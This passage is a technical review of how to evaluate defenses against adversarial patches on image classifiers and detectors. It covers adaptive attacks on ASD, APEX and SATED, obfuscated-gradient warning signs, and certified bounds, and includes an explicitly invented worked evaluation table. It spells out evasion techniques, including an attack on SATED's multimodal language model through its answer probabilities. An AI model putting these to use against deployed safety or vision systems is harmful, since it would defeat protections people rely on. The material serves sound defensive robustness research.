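The Jedi experiment doesn't need Jedi's gradient. The protection is probably real if patches become almost harmless before their entropy drops below Jedi's threshold, but it is not real if a patch with four brightness values evades Jedi and still hides people.

If an attack on DIFFender succeeds when the random draw is known but fails on new draws, randomness provides the protection. The evaluator would then have to check whether that protection holds when the attack averages over more draws. If the attack fails even with a known draw, randomness can't be the explanation.

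### Spectral decomposition: a trade-off with numbers

Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), by Zhang and colleagues, has the most informative self-test of the removal defenses from 2025 and 2026. ASD converts the image to grayscale and uses wavelets to measure how strongly brightness varies at three scales. It masks areas with too much variation and fills them with a blurred copy of themselves.

Zhang and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on Faster R-CNN. The first used the gradient of the defended model, and the second added a loss term to suppress variation. The third restricted every patch pixel to values between 0.415 and 0.585, a range just narrow enough to keep variation inside the patch from exceeding ASD's thresholds.

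| Attack | AP with ASD (%) |
|---|---|
| Patch made without regard to ASD | 83.75 |
| Gradient of the defended model | 71.68 |
| Extra loss term | 71.85 |
| Limited pixel range | 58.78 |

Zhang and colleagues note that blurring preserves the gradient. This is true of the fill, but the mask still comes from a threshold, so an attacker can't use the gradient to find out how to avoid the mask. An evaluator who stopped at the first two attacks would have overestimated AP by about 13 points.

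The third attack uses the safest kind of stand-in objective, because meeting the constraint guarantees that ASD leaves the inside of the patch alone. Unrestricted patches lowered AP by 59 points without a defense, and constrained patches lowered it by 38 points with ASD in place. The constraint therefore weakens the patch, but a patch that evades ASD keeps almost two thirds of the undefended effect.

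The true worst case is probably lower than 58.78%, since the pixel limit rules out many other patches that ASD would miss. By ASD's formulas, a ramp that brightens by 0.04 per pixel stays under all three thresholds, although it goes from black to white in 25 pixels. ASD also can't detect a pattern of red and green areas with the same gray value. The attack with the extra loss term could in principle have found such patches, but Zhang and colleagues list only one weight for that term.

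Zhang and colleagues recommend combining ASD with a detector that was adversarially trained on faint changes to the whole image. The combination scored at least 88.0% under all three attacks, compared with 55.5% for the trained detector alone. However, the argument behind it has a gap. The paper proves that small pixel changes cause little wavelet variation, but it doesn't follow that a patch with little variation must consist of small pixel changes, as the paper concludes. A plain white square on a black jacket has no variation inside it, yet it changes every pixel it covers as much as possible. Smooth patches with high contrast would therefore be the natural next test of the combined defense.

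### APEX: adaptive losses that miss their targets

Wang and colleagues also report an adaptive evaluation of APEX, their defense. It first crops the image to boxes that might contain a person, including low-confidence ones. It then builds two heat maps, one from mutual information in a blurred image and one from unusual edges. Finally, it uses SAM to outline the patch and inpaints it.

The paper optimized patches for 500 rounds with three modified losses. APEX restored AP to slightly below its level under the ordinary attack, which the paper describes as partial robustness. None of the three losses sends a gradient through SAM or the inpainting step, which is reasonable, but the losses have other problems.

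The first loss counts the boxes whose confidence exceeds a threshold. A count is a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Unless the code uses a smooth substitute, this term contributes nothing to the gradient and the attack is the same as the ordinary one. Adding up the confidences instead would fix this.

The second loss, called a mutual information loss, only matches the average color and the spread of colors in the blurred patch to those around it. Two patches with the same average and spread, such as a smooth ramp and a scatter of dots, can have very different mutual information with their surroundings. The third loss adds the first two together. The main text also mentions a term aimed at the edge heat map, but the formulas don't include one.

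An attacker might not need any of these losses. With the published settings, APEX marks the hottest 15% of pixels in each box and removes an outlined segment only if the marked pixels cover more than 70% of it. If SAM outlines the patch as one segment, APEX can't remove a patch that fills more than about 21% of the box, however suspicious it looks. Wang and colleagues don't report an adaptive attack that varies the patch's size.

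The extra computation slows the attacker down, but it is hardly a serious obstacle. The slowest attack took 50 seconds per round, or about seven hours in total.

### SATED and concept-based masking

Jing and colleagues built SATED, which prompts a multimodal language model to find image regions that don't belong in the scene. The model reasons in text and outputs boxes and points. SAM turns these into a mask, and a diffusion model fills in the masked area. The paper's only sentence on adaptive testing reports that an attack designed for SATED had almost no effect. It doesn't specify what the attack optimized, which of the three models it went through, or what the AP was under attack, so the result can't support a claim of robustness.

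SATED's boxes come out as text, so an attacker can't differentiate the whole pipeline in the usual way. But the language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the attacker can use the gradient of the probability of "no patch". If the model gives that answer, SATED has nothing to mask, and the other two models don't matter. The attack would then need only a second loss term for the detector. SATED already missed 35% of one kind of patch that wasn't designed to evade it, so an attacker would have a starting point.

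Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Concept-Based Masking* that they ran no adaptive attack. Their defense splits a classifier's internal activity into "concepts", finds the two that influence the prediction most, and blurs the 5% of pixels that activate each of them most strongly. On images that had fooled the undefended classifier, its accuracy was 94% to 96%, compared with 90% to 92% for PatchCleanser. This doesn't show that concept-based masking is more robust, because PatchCleanser is a certified defense and nobody designed these patches to evade concept-based masking.

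Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could manipulate the concepts, but they leave this for future work. A patch could spread its influence over more than two concepts. It could also be just weak enough that the defense blurs the real object instead, which may have happened with Digital Watermarking.

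## How can an evaluator tell robustness from a failed attack?

The main way to tell robustness from a failed attack is to look for results that should be impossible. An attacker with more knowledge, a larger patch or more time can always do at least as well as one with less. If the stronger attacker does worse in tests, its attack has missed a patch that would have worked. Such checks can expose a failed attack, but a defense whose evaluation passes all of them isn't necessarily robust.

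### Five warning signs, adapted to patches

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of obfuscated gradients. They wrote the list for attacks that add faint noise to the whole image, so the signs need some changes for patch removal pipelines.

| Original sign | Version for a removal pipeline |
|---|---|
| One step does more damage than many steps | More attack steps leave accuracy higher |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | Gradient-free search, or an attack that ignores the defense, beats the adaptive attack |
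| Unlimited noise doesn't always succeed | A patch as large as the image leaves accuracy above chance |
| Random sampling finds harmful inputs that the gradient attack missed | Random textures or positions give harmful patches that the gradient attack missed |
| More noise doesn't raise the success rate | A larger patch does no more damage |

Accuracy against the strongest possible digital attack can't rise with patch size, because an attacker with a large region can copy any smaller patch and fill the remaining pixels with the original photo. Measured accuracy may still rise because defenses find a big noisy patch more easily. Zheng and colleagues found in their benchmark that defenses detected larger patches better but protected the object detector less well, as expected. If measured accuracy does rise, the evaluator can start the search for a large patch from the best small one.

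When the patch covers the whole image, none of the original photo is left, so no defense can do better than guessing. But a drop to chance accuracy is weak evidence that the attack works, because the defense may have blacked out the entire image.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack doesn't improve. But an attack stuck on a plateau won't improve either, even if the defense is weak, because a gradient that is zero for 200 steps will be zero for 400.

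In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked a defense that combines several different networks. A larger step size lowered its accuracy from 48% to 26%, and using 250 steps lowered it to 10%. More steps didn't lower it further, so the attack seemed to have converged. Three repetitions lowered accuracy to 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from an image the model already gets wrong and works back toward the original, which lowered accuracy to 0% after a few repetitions.

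Carlini and colleagues recommend running at least one attack without gradients and one that uses only the model's final answer. The evaluator should compare their results with the gradient attack's image by image, because a gradient attack that does better on average can still fail on individual images.

Tramèr and colleagues broke a defense whose loss is made of small flat steps, somewhat like a hard mask's. Their attack averaged over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at every iteration, and it reduced the accuracy of the defense's strongest version from a claimed 50% to 0.16%. For a removal pipeline, the perturbations have to be large enough to change the mask, and the attack has to compare losses, because averaged gradients leave out the jumps in the loss. Gradient-free attacks also tend to do badly against random defenses, so their failure against a random inpainter is little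 evidence that the inpainter is robust.

Tramèr and colleagues call it a red flag when an adaptive attack does hardly better than one that ignores the defense. They found this with a defense that blends each input with other images, which kept about 57% accuracy under its designers' adaptive attack and 63% under an attack that ignored it. An attack that differentiated through the blending reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same network had without the defense. SAC's evaluation showed the same warning sign, with a difference of one point between the two kinds of attack on COCO.

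### Automated checks and automated attackers

Software can check for some of these failures. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines six tests that an evaluator can run on an attack's log. One flags a gradient that is exactly zero or can't be computed. Another flags an attack whose best loss is still improving by 1% or more of its total range over the last ten steps, which means the attack stopped too early. A third flags an input that fools the stand-in model the attacker optimized against but not the real defense.

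The suggested fix for a zero gradient is to replace the derivative that causes it with the identity. Doing this for a whole removal module stops the zero-gradient alarm but doesn't fix the attack, because the new gradient doesn't account for the localizer. The third alarm should then go off, because the patch works against the downstream model but not against the full pipeline.

Pintor and colleagues also found a bug in the projected gradient descent code of four popular attack libraries. The code returned the last image of a run even when an earlier one had succeeded. Xu and colleagues attacked PatchZero with one of these libraries, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. If their version still had the bug, PatchZero's true accuracy is lower than they reported. The bug matters more for hard masks than for most defenses because a patch near the threshold can easily succeed on one step and get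 masked on the next.

AutoAttack, a ready-made bundle of attacks, is still the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). When it finds no successful attack, it returns the original image. An evaluator who runs it on a smoothed copy of the pipeline and then tests the output on the real pipeline may therefore be testing an unattacked image.

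*Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review and automated testing tool, describes a newer failure called imbalanced gradients, in which one term of the loss has a much larger gradient than the others and steers the attack in a poor direction. An attack designed around this problem beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. The joint attack on a localizer and a detector can fail this way, so it helps to log the size of each term's gradient separately.

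Tramèr and colleagues insisted that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving language model agents the papers and code of published defenses. The best agent broke 21% of the real defenses. Another broke 75% of a set of defenses rewritten as homework exercises but only 13% of the real ones. Much stronger models have appeared since March 2025, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now. Agents suit this job because anyone can check a successful attack by running the defense on the result, but an agent's failure is no better evidence of robustness than a person's.

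### Tests for the mask

General checks treat the defense as a black box and use only its loss. A removal pipeline also produces a mask at every step, and an evaluator can usually see from the mask why an attack failed.

The simplest test is to count the steps on which the patch gradient is zero. If it is zero on most steps, the attack barely optimized the patch, and the measured accuracy is almost no evidence about the defense's robustness. A low count doesn't rule out a failed attack, because the gradient as a whole can be nonzero when most pixels have zero gradient. For example, if the mask covers all but a one-pixel rim of a 100-by-100 patch, 96% of the pixels have zero gradient. The evaluator should therefore count the pixels with zero gradient too.

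The log should also show how well the mask covers the patch at each step. The usual measure, intersection over union, divides the area that mask and patch share by the total area they cover. It mixes up two very different errors. Take a patch of 10,000 pixels:

| Mask | Intersection over union | Patch pixels left for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the patch and 5,000 background pixels | 0.67 | 0 |
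| Covers 6,700 patch pixels and nothing else | 0.67 | 3,300 |

This may be partly why overlap predicted protection so poorly in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark. NAPGuard's masks overlapped the patches most, but NutNet protected the detectors best with only average overlap. Recording the covered share of the patch and the number of wrongly masked pixels separately is more useful. If the mask covers the patch from the first attack step to the last, the attack never found a patch that evades the mask, which suggests obfuscation. If coverage drops and the model's output is still correct, the mask's gradient isn't the problem. The patches that escape the mask may be harmless, or the attack may not be optimizing strongly enough for harmful ones.

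**Attacking the localizer alone** checks whether the attack's search works. The attacker optimizes the patch only to avoid being masked, without trying to fool the downstream model. Unless the localizer raises a false alarm on the clean image, a solution exists, because the region's original pixels trigger no mask. The search should therefore succeed on nearly every image. If it doesn't, the localizer's gradient is unusable or the code has a bug. Success isn't evidence against the defense, since the hidden patch may not fool the downstream model.

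The evaluator can next run the same attack from one of those hidden patches, such as the original pixels or a crop from another photo. Most attacks start from random noise, which a localizer detects easily, so they begin on the plateau. If the attack succeeds only from the hidden patch, the earlier run failed because obfuscation left it stuck. If both runs fail, the starting point wasn't the problem. The attack should also reject any step that brings the mask back. Otherwise it may cross the detection threshold and get stuck anyway.

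**A soft mask in the forward pass** removes the plateau. The evaluator replaces the threshold with a sigmoid, optimizes the patch against this smooth pipeline, and then scores it on the real one. In the one-pixel pipeline, using the localizer's score as the mask let the attack lower the pixel's brightness from 0.8 to 0.39. The real pipeline keeps a pixel of that brightness, so the loss there is 0.78, compared with 0 for the attack that used the hard mask's gradient. If soft-mask patches do more damage on the real pipeline than the original attack did, obfuscated gradients weakened the original attack. Patches that fool only the soft pipeline don't show whether the defense is robust, because a partly masked patch can do damage that a real mask would prevent.

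**Perfect and missing masks** give the range within which an attack's result should normally fall. Xu and colleagues ran PatchZero with the true mask on RESISC-45, where the patches cover 9% of the image:

| Setting | Accuracy under projected gradient descent (%) |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 92.9 |
| Perfect mask | 87.8 |
| PatchZero, attack ignores it | 87.5 |
| PatchZero, BPDA attack | 81.2 |
| No defense | 3.0 |

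Covering 9% of the picture lowers the score by about five points, whatever the patch looks like. The attack that ignored PatchZero lowered it hardly any further, while BPDA lowered it by another six points. A result close to the perfect-mask score means the localizer found the tested patches accurately, but it doesn't show whether better patches exist. A result well below that score means the attack affected the mask, so the gradient was at least somewhat useful.

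An attack should almost always succeed against an undefended classifier. On ImageNet, the masked Carlini-Wagner attack left the undefended classifier with 49.57% accuracy, while AutoPGD left it with 9.40%. The Carlini-Wagner attack was evidently weak with Xu and colleagues' settings, so a defense's high accuracy against it is little evidence of robustness.

As another control, Carlini and colleagues suggest trying any new attack on a defense that others have already broken. For example, a joint attack that can't break SAC probably has a bug.

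### A worked evaluation

Suppose an evaluator tests a removal pipeline with a trained localizer, a hard mask and a black fill. **All numbers here are invented.** The pipeline correctly classifies 160 of 200 test photos when nobody attacks. Under attack, 154 stay correct with a perfect mask, compared with 8 with no defense.

The last column counts only photos that survived every attack up to that point.

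| | Attack | Correct under this attack | Correct under all so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ignores the defense | 152 | 152 |
| 2 | True gradient of the full pipeline | 155 | 151 |
| 3 | STE from random noise, 200 steps | 148 | 144 |
| 4 | Same, 400 steps | 148 | 144 |
| 5 | Localizer alone | 156 | 143 |
| 6 | STE, starting from the patches in row 5 | 104 | 98 |
| 7 | Soft mask, scored on the real pipeline | 116 | 88 |
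| 8 | Joint attack, one weight | 62 | 54 |
| 9 | Joint attack, five weights, five restarts | 42 | 38 |
| 10 | Gradient-free search from the patches in row 9 | 41 | 37 |
| 11 | Joint attack, twice the steps, ten restarts | 39 | 36 |

In row 2, the log shows a zero gradient on 97% of steps, so the evaluator disregards the high accuracy. Using a straight-through estimator (STE) fixes the zero gradients, but the attack still does barely better than the one that ignored the defense. On most photos, the mask still covers the whole patch at the end, and doubling the number of steps doesn't change the result. An evaluator who stopped here would report 72% accuracy and an adaptive attack that appears to have converged.

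The localizer-only attack then hides the patch on 197 of the 200 photos. These patches do almost no harm, but they show that hiding is possible and that the localizer's gradient works. Starting the STE attack from them lowers the combined count from 143 to 98. Only the starting point changed, so the earlier runs were stuck, which is the clearest evidence of obfuscation in the evaluation.

The soft-mask attack is weaker overall than the one before it, but it breaks ten photos that no earlier attack had broken. These count because a real attacker can pick the best method for each photo, and Athalye and colleagues also recommend scoring this way. The joint attack does the most damage, and trying more weights increases the damage further.

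After that, a very different search and a much longer one each reduce the number of surviving photos by only one. The evaluator stops and reports that accuracy under attack is at most 18% on these photos. With only 200 photos, the figure for all photos could differ by about five points either way. The defense protects at most 18% of these photos, and possibly fewer, because up to eight survived without it.

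Small gains alone are a poor reason to stop, as row 4 shows. Before an evaluator stops, the gains should stay small across attacks that work differently, and every warning sign should be explained. Impatience is also a poor reason to stop, since, as Athalye and colleagues point out, a defense doesn't become more robust just because each attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

An evaluator can sometimes tell that an attack is near its limit by attacking the downstream model alone. Tramèr and colleagues attacked ME-Net, which resembles masking and inpainting because it drops random pixels and reconstructs the image. Averaging 40 gradients per step lowered its accuracy from 35% to 15%. They then attacked the classifier without the reconstruction and couldn't get its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged images had made the classifier somewhat robust, so a better attack on the full defense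 probably wouldn't have lowered accuracy much further.

Suppose instead that rows 6 to 11 had all left about 140 photos correct, and the log included patches that escaped the mask without causing a misclassification. Then there would be no sign of obfuscation, and 70% would be a believable estimate, though still only an upper bound.

### Why attacks only give an upper bound

An attack tests only some of the allowed patches, so a photo that survives it may still be misclassified with a different patch. Measured accuracy is therefore never below true robust accuracy, provided that the patches obey the threat model and the evaluator scores them on the real pipeline, with fresh random draws if the defense is random.

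To get a lower bound, someone has to prove that no allowed patch can work. If $A$ stands for the share of photos that stay correct,

$$A_{\text{certified}} \le A_{\text{true}} \le A_{\text{attacked}}$$

Certified masking defenses provide the left-hand side without trying to locate the patch. PatchCleanser tries a set of masks placed so that at least one covers the patch wherever it is. By the coverage formula in Lyu, Lin and colleagues' *CertMask* (2025), a mask of width $m$ completely covers a patch of width $p$ if the patch's center lies in a strip of width $m-p$. For a 32-pixel patch and 100-pixel masks, that strip is 68 pixels wide, so four masks in each direction, or 16 in total, are enough for an image 224 pixels wide.

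Suppose the classifier labels a clean photo correctly under each mask alone and under every pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch and mask A covers it, then applying A, with or without a second mask, gives the same image as applying those masks to the clean photo, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

PatchCleanser first applies each mask alone. If all the answers agree, they match the answer under mask A, so they are correct. If they disagree, PatchCleanser accepts a minority answer only if it stays the same under every possible second mask. Wrong answers can't pass, because mask A is one of the second masks. If the correct answer is in the minority, it passes when mask A is the first mask. If no minority answer passes, PatchCleanser returns the majority answer, which must be correct.

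This argument doesn't depend on how the attacker searches, so obfuscated gradients can't inflate the certified figure. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) provides a guarantee differently, using a network in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image, for example 17 by 17 pixels, compared with 483 by 483 in a standard ResNet-50. A small patch can then corrupt only a few features, and the defense masks features that look abnormally strong.

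Lyu and colleagues measured certified accuracy on ImageNet for patches covering 2% of the image. PatchCleanser reached 53.0% with a ResNet and 62.1% with a vision transformer. One version of PatchGuard reached 26.0%, and its clean accuracy was only 54.6%.

The ResNet figure gives a lower bound on PatchCleanser's accuracy under attack, and tests by Xu and colleagues give an upper bound. They used patches of the same relative size, also on ImageNet and with a similar ResNet, and PatchCleanser kept 63.6% accuracy under the strongest of their three attacks. If the setups match closely enough, its true accuracy under attack is between 53% and 64%. PatchZero kept at most 55.5% in the same tests and has no lower bound, so its best case is only slightly above PatchCleanser's guaranteed accuracy.

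CertMask reports 75.5% certified accuracy with the vision transformer, higher than PatchCleanser's, but its proof has a gap. Its theorems show that a fixed number of masks, say six, will cover the patch, but not that the voting rule then picks the correct label. The rule returns a label that appears exactly six times if there is one, and otherwise the majority label. If a seventh mask also gives the correct label and all the others give the same wrong one, no label appears exactly six times and the wrong label wins by majority. Until someone closes this gap, 75.5% isn't a reliable lower bound.

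Even a sound certificate holds only under its assumptions. PatchCleanser and PatchGuard need an upper limit on the patch's size, and their standard guarantees allow only one patch. These guarantees no longer hold if an attacker adds a second patch or uses one larger than the defender planned for. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy with the transformer falls from 66.4% for 1% patches to 59.0% for 3% patches. Carlini and colleagues add that the proof applies only to the photos someone has checked, not to new ones.

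ObjectSeeker, a certified defense for object detectors, tries possible patch locations, and Zheng and colleagues say the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches. They tested it with one and two patches, but their table has no result for three. Zhang and colleagues, who used faint noise to fool commercial models, conclude that no defense yet combines guarantees, scalability and practical robustness.
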